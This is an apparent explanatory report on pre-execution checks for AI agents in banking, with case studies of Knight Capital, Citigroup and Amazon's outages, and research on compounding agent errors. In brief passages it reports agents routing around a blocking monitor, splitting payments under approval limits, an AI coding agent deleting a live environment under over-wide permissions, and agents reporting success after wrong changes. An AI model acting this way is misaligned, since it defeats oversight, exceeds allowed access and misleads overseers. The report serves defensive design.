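# Checking AI answers and actions before they take effect in regulated industries, and how small errors become serious incidents

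## What is checked before an AI system acts, and why regulated firms do it

A pre-execution check is any test that an answer or action from an AI system must pass before it takes effect. Banks, insurers, hospitals and law firms run such checks because they now let AI systems draft letters, prepare payments, suggest medical orders and edit records, and they answer to clients and regulators for the result. Many of these systems are AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps using tools such as databases, payment systems or email. A proposed action is a specific change that an agent has asked for but nobody has yet carried out.

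For example, a business customer emails its bank an invoice from a parts supplier and asks the bank to pay it. An AI agent at the bank opens the attachment, reads the supplier's name, account number and the amount of €4,820, looks up the supplier in the customer's records, and proposes a payment. The bank can stop the payment at six points between the customer's request and settlement, when the money reaches the supplier's bank.

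1. Before the agent starts work. If the agent writes out its plan first (read the invoice, find the supplier, compare account numbers, create the payment, email the customer), the bank can reject a plan that creates the payment before comparing the numbers.
2. At the checkpoint, which is the software between the agent and the system it wants to change. Program logic there can refuse a payment above a limit, a payment to an account that differs from the one on file, or a second payment of the same invoice.
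3. Still at the checkpoint, where another AI model can read the invoice afresh and compare it with the proposed payment.
4. On the screen of the approver, the person whose consent the payment needs before it runs.
5. Inside the payment system, which screens payments against sanctions lists and fraud patterns whether a clerk or an agent prepared them.
6. In the queue. A payment dated for tomorrow waits there, and staff can cancel it until the bank sends it.

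An instant payment settles seconds after its release, so it spends almost no time in a queue. After settlement, the bank can only ask for the money back, and the recipient may refuse or have already spent it.

Different checks catch different errors. Suppose the invoice is for €4,820, written in continental notation as 4.820,00. An agent that drops the punctuation proposes a payment of €482,000, and a simple limit stops it. An agent that reads the point as a decimal mark proposes €4.82, which passes any upper limit the bank would set. The payment system reports success, and the supplier is underpaid by more than €4,800. This is a silent failure, meaning an action that runs without an error message but has a different effect from the one intended.

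Misreadings like this are not unusual. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that included case studies collected from firms. In one, a medium-sized commercial bank used AI to extract figures from the financial documents of small businesses applying for loans, with "over 80%" accuracy. That may be good enough for a draft that a credit officer will read, but it is far too low for paying invoices unchecked.

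### Answers and actions

An answer is text or a figure that a person reads and may then use, correct or ignore. An action changes something outside the conversation, such as by sending money, entering a medication order or overwriting a record. An insurer in the same report uses AI to produce answers. Its front-line staff email underwriters about 4,000 enquiries a month, and an AI system now drafts a preliminary assessment of each in about 45 seconds, where the old process took between one and three days. The underwriting team then reviews the draft. A wrong draft wastes a few minutes if the reviewer notices the error, and it does harm only if somebody relies on it.

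Whether something counts as an answer or an action depends on the setting. A draft letter is an answer while it sits in a lawyer's folder, but sending it to the court is an action. A chatbot's reply to a customer about loan terms takes effect as soon as the customer reads it, so any check has to happen before then.

Actions are harder to undo mainly because other people act on them. The supplier ships the next order, the nurse gives the drug, the other side's lawyer replies to the filing. One action also tends to trigger others. A payment produces a confirmation email and an entry in the accounts, and recovering the money corrects neither. The reversal is a new action that somebody must authorise and that can itself go wrong. The FSB warns that an agent's unauthorised actions can be difficult or impossible for people to correct, and that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and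 make an error in any of them. The difficulty varies a great deal. Staff can restore an edited customer address from the previous version in a minute, if they know that it is wrong.

### The three moments of checking

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of agents built on large language models, the kind of AI that generates text. It defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions the agent can take with its tools. It sorts checks by when they happen: on the whole plan before it starts, on each action before it runs, or on the record of actions afterwards.

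In principle, checking the whole plan can prevent the most harm, because nothing has happened yet and rejecting the plan only takes time. It suits rules about order, such as requiring an agent to verify a person's identity before opening that person's data. But it requires a complete plan, and many agents choose each step based on the last result. The invoice agent, for example, cannot determine how to handle a mismatched account number until it has looked into it. Of the 38 studies, 15 check at this point, and most of those need a finite workflow that someone has defined in advance. A sound plan can also lead to a wrong action. "Pay the invoice amount" is a good step, but the misread €4.82 appears only when the agent fills in the payment.

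A check run before each action uses the real values, such as a payment's amount and account, and works even when the agent plans as it goes. It cannot judge actions the agent has not yet generated. For example, if payments above €10,000 need a person's consent, an agent could split a €28,000 invoice into three roughly equal payments, and each would pass unless the checkpoint keeps a running total.

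The evidence for checking at this moment is mixed. In one study of household agents that Dantas and colleagues cite, this kind of monitoring cut unsafe actions by about 65%. In another, on agents that handle customer transactions, the monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes and in most settings completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule. A bank that counts only blocked payments could think its checkpoint is excellent while hardly any invoices are paid properly. However, the 94% result comes from a single study, and the survey gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, so these figures are not a reliable guide to what a bank would see.

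The record of a finished run contains everything the agent did, including patterns that can't be seen in any single action, such as two agents paying the same invoice from two copies of the email. Reviewing the record comes too late to prevent harm in that run, but it can prevent the next case if someone reads it soon enough and has a kill switch, a control that immediately halts all or part of an automated system.

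Dantas and colleagues use "pre-execution" only for the check on the whole plan and call the check on each action "runtime verification". In the wider sense of the term, both are pre-execution checks because both happen before an action takes effect.

### Rules, models and people

Firms can use three kinds of check at the first two moments. A fixed-rule check is ordinary program logic that always gives the same result for the same input. In a second-model check, another AI model, or another run of the same one, judges the answer or proposed action. Human approval holds the action until a person consents to it.

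Each check can fail in two ways. A miss is a wrong answer or action that the check lets through, and a false block is a correct one that the check stops or sends to a person needlessly. Lowering the payment limit from €10,000 to €1,000 will usually reduce misses, but it will also send hundreds of ordinary invoices to a person for review. Human reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without examining it enough. The FSB lists the assumption that involving a human makes oversight effective as a common misconception.

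Sometimes a check can't be completed because the supplier database is offline, the second model returns nothing, or the approver is on leave. A checkpoint that fails closed then refuses the action, and the invoice is held. One that fails open keeps work moving by letting the action through unchecked, even though something is already wrong.

Human approval is sometimes most valuable where a single decision will be repeated many times. One large international bank in the FSB's report uses an agent to look for new patterns of fraud and propose rules for detecting them. The fraud analytics team approves every rule before it goes live. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's rules on card fraud, and the bank credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in a year. The bank processes millions of payments a day, so a bad rule could block many legitimate ones. Reviewing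 a rule is therefore a much better use of an analyst's time than reviewing a single payment.

### What makes a sector regulated

A bank that pays a customer's money into the wrong account has broken a duty to that customer, whereas an online shop that pays the wrong account loses its own money and corrects its books. Doctors also owe duties to their patients, and lawyers to their clients and the court. A named manager may have to answer personally for the bank's mistake, as under the UK's Senior Managers Regime. The bank must also keep records that let an outsider work out later what happened and who agreed to it, and a regulator can demand those records and impose a fine.

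Record-keeping matters more in the design of checks than it may seem. A regulated firm has to show that a test ran, on what data, and who overrode it, so a test that catches errors but leaves no record is of limited use.

Raymond Chan, who is responsible for enforcement at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the territory's banking regulator, told a conference that the authority would never accept AI as an excuse for faulty internal controls, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026). The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* reports that regulators generally hold financial firms accountable for their AI systems, even those bought from a vendor, though this principle becomes harder to apply when a vendor supplies and manages a more autonomous system.

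Firms are less sure of this than their regulators. In a worldwide survey for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated institution, but only 18% of financial firms did. The firms' most common answer was that it depends on the case. A firm that builds its checks on that answer may find that its regulator holds it responsible when it did not expect to be.

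### How far financial firms already use agents

Agents are common in finance, but those that move money are still rare. The most recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents. The same share used them to support decisions made by people, 46% let them execute actions within preset rules, 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions, and 2% gave them broad autonomy. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents to initiate payments, execute trades or approve outcomes for customers, so the invoice agent is ahead of most of the industry.

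The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 firms worldwide between October 2025 and January 2026 and found lower adoption, with 52% adopting agents and more than half of those still running pilots. Participation was voluntary, the firms assessed themselves, and many were small. Definitions are also loose, and in *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise treating claims of adoption with some skepticism. The 46% is probably the most relevant figure for anyone designing checks, since an agent that only advises has no proposed actions to stop.

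### Dual approval

Much of this comes from a rule that banks followed long before they had AI. Under dual approval, also called "maker-checker" or the "four-eyes principle", the person who prepares a transaction may not release it. One clerk enters the payment, the system holds it, and a second clerk, under a separate login, compares it with the invoice and releases it. Fraud then requires two dishonest people, and a mistake goes through only if the second clerk misses it. If the first clerk gets one payment in a hundred wrong and the second misses one error in ten, about one payment in a thousand goes out wrong.

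That arithmetic holds only if the second clerk is at least as likely to catch the errors the first clerk tends to make as any other errors. When both clerks read the same smudged digit on the same scan, the second check adds very little.

An agent can easily take the place of the clerk who prepares a payment. For agents that execute financial transactions, the FSB suggests requiring human approval or dual authorisation above a set value, restricting the agent's direct access to payment systems so that a person has to carry out the final step, and keeping an audit trail of the agent's transactions. These suggestions are not binding, and most would be familiar to staff in a bank's payments department.

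However, dual approval can easily become a formality. Suppose a clerk tells the agent to pay an invoice and then approves the payment herself. The log shows two identities, the agent's and hers, but only one person has looked at the payment, and she requested it. To prevent this, the checkpoint has to compare the approver with whoever instructed the agent, and refuse the approval when they are the same person.

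An agent can also prepare thousands of payments in a day, whereas a clerk enters few enough for a colleague to check. The FSB considers it impractical for people to monitor agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows. An approver who consistently accepts whatever the agent recommends still formally satisfies the rule, but the FSB advises firms to investigate such approvers.

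## Incidents in which a small fault became serious, traced step by step

Some of the most detailed public accounts of a small fault turning into a large loss come from stock trading, where regulators can demand a firm's records and reconstruct events almost to the minute. Two such incidents, at Knight Capital in 2012 and at Citigroup's London trading business in 2022, involved programs following instructions that people had written in advance, not AI. They are still useful to anyone designing checks for AI agents, because an agent's orders and payments pass through the same kind of software at the same speed.

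AI tools played some part in outages at Amazon in December 2025 and March 2026, but Amazon and the press disagree about how large a part. Because Amazon is a retailer and technology company, no financial regulator has examined its records.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it made an error that lasted about 45 minutes and cost it more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case brought against the firm by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

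Knight sent orders to the exchanges through a program called SMARS, which split each customer order (the "parent order") into smaller "child orders" depending on how many shares were on offer. An old function in SMARS, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier step in SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The change had broken it, but this had no effect for seven years because nothing switched Power Peg on.

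In the summer of 2012, the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code to take part. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes/no setting on an order that determines which function runs. From 27 July, Knight copied the new code onto the eight SMARS servers in stages. One technician missed a server, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the work. The same flag therefore started the new code on seven servers and the broken Power Peg on the eighth.

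The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending 97 emails to a group of Knight staff, naming SMARS and giving the error "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg had been out of use since 2003, so the error might have puzzled anyone who remembered that. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30, or used them afterwards to find the cause.

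Once trading opened, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server, which kept sending child orders in rapid succession because it did not count what it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. By the end, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others.

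Knight had checks, but they were in the wrong places to catch this fault. The systems that received customer orders tested them for errors before passing them on, and these 212 orders were valid at that point. Nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders that had gone in. A price cap did not cover orders for the opening auction that customers had sent before the market opened, and all 212 were of this kind. The unwanted shares collected in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but no software stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed its limit in about a second.

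Senior staff at Knight saw the positions building up in that account as soon as the market opened, but the firm took about 45 minutes to stop the problem. The staff's monitoring screen displayed no limits, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from other sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

The delay was partly due to Knight having no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers too.

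The loss left Knight with serious capital problems, and its trades moved prices for other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, much smaller than the loss, in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

The SEC points to several checks that could have prevented this incident: a second look at the installation, a procedure for handling the emails, and a retest of Power Peg in 2005. Each would have caught this particular fault. A check on the orders leaving SMARS would have been more general. If a customer asked for 500 shares and the firm had already traded 500, the check would block any further child orders. It would work against any bug that made the router send repeated orders, even if nobody knew about Power Peg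 or the missed server.

In October 2011, one of Knight's desks mistakenly quoted prices based on leftover test data, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not use the incident to check whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. Its compliance staff mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

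### Citigroup's London trading desk, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order to sell $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) investigated, as did the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large financial firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) has the more detailed timeline, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) covers the years of warnings before the error.

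The trader wanted to offset part of the risk from a client's trade by selling a basket, meaning many stocks at once in the proportions of an index. One tool for building such baskets was unavailable that morning, so the trader went straight to the order system. Its entry screen had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a $444 billion basket of 349 stocks in 13 countries.

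The trader did check the total, but in a field that was not working properly. The field multiplied the number of units by a price from an outside data feed. Because the feed was down, the software used a price of −1. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen displayed the true value. If the software had displayed an error instead of substituting a price, the trader would have had a reason to look at them.

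At 08:56, the order system showed a single box with 711 warnings. Only 18 were visible at a time, and the software did not require the trader to scroll through all of them, which would have taken about 40 screens. Some warnings were about hard blocks, which cancel an order and cannot be overridden, but most were about soft blocks, which a trader can override. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without reading the whole list, then clicked OK on another box that showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

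The hard blocks had cancelled $248 billion of the basket. They let the rest through because they applied limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares to each stock separately. The average order in the mistaken basket was worth about $1.3 billion, which was below the $2 billion limit but far above the roughly $166,000 that the trader intended. Checking payments one at a time has the same weakness, because an agent can split an invoice into payments that are each below the approval limit.

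The basket as a whole had only a soft block, at $100 million. It went off, but because market data was missing, it could not show the basket's total value, or "wave notional". Its message was "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The check had in effect failed open, with a message that few people would find alarming among 710 others.

The orders then went to CitiSmart, Citigroup's automated trading system. The table gives the FCA's rounded figures for what became of the basket.

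| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancelled orders before they reached CitiSmart | 58 | $248bn |
| CitiSmart rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| CitiSmart suspended orders after selling had begun | 242 | $163bn |
| Orders remained free to trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6bn |

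CitiSmart sold $1.4 billion of shares before the cancellation, about 24 times what the trader had wanted to sell. It would probably have sold much more if it had not been set to spread the selling over the rest of the day. The suspensions also helped, but they came late. By the time of the cancellation, 283 of the 284 orders in CitiSmart had sold at least some shares.

One control suspended trading in a stock when its price had moved too far since the order began. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it again until after the incident. On the day of the incident, the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA found that the 5% threshold would have suspended more.

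Staff were also supposed to monitor such orders, but the desk that normally did so was understaffed. Because of planned leave, it had handed over at 08:48, eight minutes before the warning box appeared, to a desk that usually looked after clients' orders. In the first few seconds, CitiSmart generated 284 alerts in the monitoring tool, one for each order above $25 million, and the covering desk did not escalate them. As European markets fell, its staff phoned other desks and read the newswires to find out why.

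A separate risk team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the PRA. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later.

The trader was the first to notice. At 09:07, a screen that measures the desk's market exposure showed a negative figure of $800 million, which was growing quickly, when it should have shown a positive one of about $1.1 billion. The trader went back to the order system, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 09:10:30, about 14 minutes after CitiSmart began selling.

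Citigroup lost $48 million. A broad index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million.

The FCA is definite that a hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had such a block since 2013, and its limit in 2022 was $4 billion. The London desk got one eleven days after the incident. But $4 billion is almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell. If the trader had typed an extra zero in the right field, the basket would have been worth $580 million and would have passed. Other checks are needed to catch these more ordinary mistakes.

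Citigroup had plenty of warning. In August 2020, its internal auditors reported that nobody monitored whether London traders had good reason to override soft blocks, including in the order system that the trader later used. In November 2020, a trader on the same group of desks closed a warning box and sent out orders with the wrong price limits, causing a minor loss. The trader explained that such boxes came up often. The PRA had also repeatedly told the firm that its trading controls were poor, and it considered the failures more serious because of those warnings.

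The PRA also describes an incident in May 2021 that resembles Knight's. Citigroup had asked its technicians to switch off a check in one system because another system already performed it. A software bug switched off three other checks, including the one against duplicate orders. Citigroup then sent an exchange about 600 orders a second in a single stock, more than a million in total. The exchange noticed the orders at 14:27, and Citigroup's technicians had stopped them by 14:45. Citigroup's monitoring did not detect them because its alerts depended on a check that the bug had disabled.

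### Amazon, December 2025 and March 2026

The evidence on Amazon is much weaker. It consists of press reports, based on internal documents and unnamed employees, and Amazon's replies, which contradict parts of the reports.

In December 2025, a system used by customers of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, went down for 13 hours, according to Reuters' February 2026 summary of the Financial Times' reporting. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes, and the agent went on to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times also reported, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (2026), that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval for the change, but in this case they did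 not.

Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and says any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. It says the event was brief and affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The Decoder reports that the affected region was in mainland China and that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

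The Financial Times and Amazon disagree about how many incidents there were. The newspaper reported a second one, which Amazon said had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon then published a post calling the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", according to GeekWire. AWS wrote an internal report on the December interruption but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* (2026), so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement.

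The two accounts of how the deletion happened are closer than the argument suggests, though, because in both, somebody had permissions that were too wide. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is close to what the Financial Times' sources said was missing. A checkpoint that blocked the deletion of a live system without a second person's consent would have stopped this one, whether the agent or the engineer had proposed it.

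Whether AI caused these incidents matters for estimating how often such incidents will happen. Amazon told The Register that it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. The Register notes in *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* (2026) that the company has provided no data that would let anyone else check.

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a single week in March 2026, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times when they added items to their carts. Business Insider's summary, *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool* (2026), reports nearly 120,000 lost orders and about 1.6 million website errors, and says an internal review named Amazon's AI tool Q as one of the primary contributors.

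On 5 March, an Amazon outage of about six hours kept shoppers from checking out, opening their accounts or seeing prices. Complaints on an outage-tracking site jumped at about 2 p.m. New York time (TTNews, *Amazon Web Outage Strands Customers*, 2026) and numbered more than 22,000 (Rogelberg, *Proceed with caution*, 2026). Amazon blamed a software code deployment (Rogelberg, 2026).

Amazon discussed the outages at a meeting the following week. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* (2026), the briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that one change could do widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg reports that the newspaper also saw a later version of the note without the reference to AI.

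Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon has not said which incident this was, but the one on 2 March is a plausible candidate, given what Business Insider reported about Q.

If Amazon's version is right, the AI system gave advice and an engineer believed it and acted on it, so having a human in between did not help. A useful check at that point would have been on the answer, such as a rule that the tool must display the age of the page it relied on. Amazon also concedes that its systems allowed the engineer's error to have a broader impact than it should have, which fits the phrase "high blast radius".

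Some of the failures happened because teams had bypassed or never set up a required two-person authorisation for code changes, according to an internal Amazon document quoted in Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* (2026). In some cases, repairing corrupted data took hours. These weaknesses have little to do with AI.

Amazon responded with 90 days of stricter reviews, extra approvals and automated checks for changes to about 335 critical systems, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* (2026). Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Both statements could be true if the extra approvals apply to everyone who changes those systems, whether or not they use AI.

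### The links they share

The table lists four weaknesses that recur in these incidents and the check most likely to have stopped each one. In the Amazon columns, "Not reported" marks facts that nobody has published.

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 | Amazon, December 2025 | Amazon, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wide permissions** | The router could send any number of orders | One trader could release $196bn | The AI tool had the engineer's permissions and needed no second approval (Financial Times) | Some teams lacked or bypassed two-person approval (Business Insider) |
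| **No running total** | The faulty code did not count shares already traded | Hard limits covered each stock but not the basket | Not reported | Not reported, but one change could affect much of the site |
| **Warnings that people could dismiss** | Staff did not act on 97 emails | The trader overrode the soft blocks without reading all 711 warnings | Kiro asks for authorisation by default; whether it did here is not public | Not reported |
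| **Slow detection** | Staff saw the positions at once but took 45 minutes to stop the orders | The trader noticed after about 10 minutes, before either monitoring team | Not reported; the outage lasted 13 hours (Financial Times) | Not reported; the outage of 5 March lasted about six hours |
| **The single check** | Refuse child orders beyond the quantity the customer asked for | A hard block on the total value of a basket | A second person's approval before anyone deletes a live system | Probably two-person approval for changes to critical systems |

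The checks for Knight and Citigroup are simple arithmetic on the proposed action and would have worked whatever caused the error. The checks for Amazon depend on a second person noticing the problem. In December, that person would only have had to question the deletion of a live system. The bad advice in March would have been harder to catch, because a reviewer who consulted the same outdated wiki might well have approved the change. Amazon has not published enough about the March incidents to tell which check would have stopped them.

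There seem to be very few detailed public reconstructions of AI incidents at regulated firms, though there is no reliable count. As the previous section described, few financial firms yet let agents move money. Slow publication may also be part of the reason. The SEC published its order on Knight more than 14 months after the incident, and the British regulators took two years over Citigroup. If regulators work at the same pace, their accounts of any serious failures in 2026 will appear in 2027 or 2028.

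## How errors accumulate over many steps and repeated actions

At Knight and Citigroup, software repeated a single mistake at high speed. An AI agent can also fail more gradually, because each step of a long task is a chance to make a new mistake. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, it has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of getting all 50 steps of a task right.

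Checking every step makes an agent much more likely to finish a task without an error. If 1% of steps go wrong, and the check catches 90% of those errors and the agent corrects them, one step in a thousand is still wrong. The chance of completing 50 steps without an error then rises to about 95% (0.999^50). The table gives the share of tasks with no errors.

| Share of steps that are right | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
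|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% |

A single check at the end could do about as well. If it caught 90% of the 50-step tasks that contained an error, about 4% of all tasks would still go wrong. A final check may be enough for a report that nobody has sent yet, but it comes too late if one of the steps was a payment. False blocks add up over many steps, just as errors do. A check at each step that stops 1% of correct steps will needlessly interrupt about four in ten 50-step tasks.

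Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic to calculate how many steps an agent can complete at a required success rate. If p is the chance that a step is right and s is the required rate, the number of steps is ln(s)/ln(p). An agent with p = 0.99 has an even chance of completing 69 steps without error, but if the firm requires a 99% success rate, it can complete only one. To complete 50 steps 99% of the time, it can make no more than about one error per 5,000 steps.

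The formula assumes that the chance of an error stays the same throughout the task and that the agent never repairs a mistake, but neither assumption is quite true of real agents.

### How one error leads to the next

An agent sometimes corrects its own errors, and the formula is then too pessimistic. For example, if it swaps two digits of an account number and the bank's lookup finds no such account, it may reread the invoice and correct the number. But an agent can also build on an error. If it enters €4.82 for an invoice of €4,820, it may then email the supplier to confirm a payment of €4.82 and mark the invoice as paid in full. Comparing the email with the payment won't reveal the error, because both show the same wrong amount.

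Sinha and colleagues used a deliberately easy task to test whether models make more errors after earlier ones. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, however, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had the correct total in fewer than half of its runs. A model with a steady accuracy of 99% per turn would have had an error-free total in 86% of runs.

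To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues altered the record of each model's earlier answers to make a chosen share of them wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free record, the models were less accurate than at the start, probably because the text had grown so long. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Length had little effect on much larger models, but they too did worse when the record contained errors. The researchers suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to add another error to a text full of them.

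Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most leading models now reason this way, so the effect may be weaker in a bank's agent. It probably has not disappeared, since adding numbers is much simpler than handling an insurance claim. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three more realistic tests of agents and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled the same pattern, though they concede that these judgements are subjective.

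Asking a model to recheck its earlier total at each turn gave mixed results. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the rechecking used up the space they had for text, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the recheck itself. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, though this suits only tasks that don't depend on much earlier turns. A similar precaution for a payment would be for the agent to take the account number from the invoice again at the last step rather than rely on its own notes.

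Many errors begin when a step fails and the agent handles the failure badly. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 507 simulated business tasks, including car insurance claims and IT requests inside an online bank. Software compared the final state of the databases with what each task required. On average across models, about 80% of failures came from agents that did not recover after a tool returned an error, a lookup found nothing or a precondition was not met. Some carried on as if the step had worked. In another 10%, the agent made an incorrect change, such as updating the wrong record, and sometimes reported success.

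A checkpoint can stop an agent from continuing after a failed step by blocking the next action until the previous one has succeeded. This cannot catch an update to the wrong record, because such an update produces no error.

### Teams of agents

Firms may also split a task among several agents, with one reading the invoice, another matching it to an order and a third preparing the payment. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a bound for agents that work unchecked on separate parts: a team of n agents fails at most n times as often as one agent. If five agents each err 1% of the time and their errors are independent, the team fails 4.9% of the time. A coordinator that catches 80% of the errors reduces this to about 1%.

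*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, alone and in four kinds of team, with the same tools and the same total amount of computing. In the "independent" teams, the agents never communicated, and the last step joined their results without comparing them. In the "centralized" teams, a coordinator assigned the work and cross-checked the results. The table shows average success rates for these two kinds of team and for teams whose members debated with each other.

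| | All six sets of tasks | Financial analysis | Planning in the game Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 34.9% | 56.8% |
| Team, no communication | 37.0% | about 55% | 17.0% |
| Team with a coordinator | 46.3% | 63.1% | 28.2% |
| Team that debates | 47.7% | 60.9% | 33.2% |

Teams with a coordinator were much more reliable than agents working in isolation, but on average they only matched a single agent. The financial tasks suited teams because different agents could study a company's filings, news and operations separately. In the planning tasks, each step depended on the one before, and dividing the work among agents used computation for messages that a single agent did not need.

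Paying an invoice is also a chain of dependent steps, so the financial result may not apply to it. In the test closest to clerical work, a set of common business activities, one agent (62.9%) did about as well as a team with a coordinator (62.1%).

Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra work that poor coordination caused, based on the amount of text the agents produced, not failure rates. A single agent failed 53% of the time, so no team could have failed 17 times as often. Based on the averages in the table, independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent.

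Whether an error spreads depends on what each agent does with a wrong input. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes an experiment that planted one error in the first agent's instructions. When the agents worked in a chain, the share that had adopted the error rose step by step. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents responded to incoming errors and used this to predict how badly errors would affect the whole team. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.84, against 0.47 for a more direct statistical prediction. A firm could similarly give each of its agents a wrong account number and see which ones pass it on.

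### Why METR's time horizon says little about reliability

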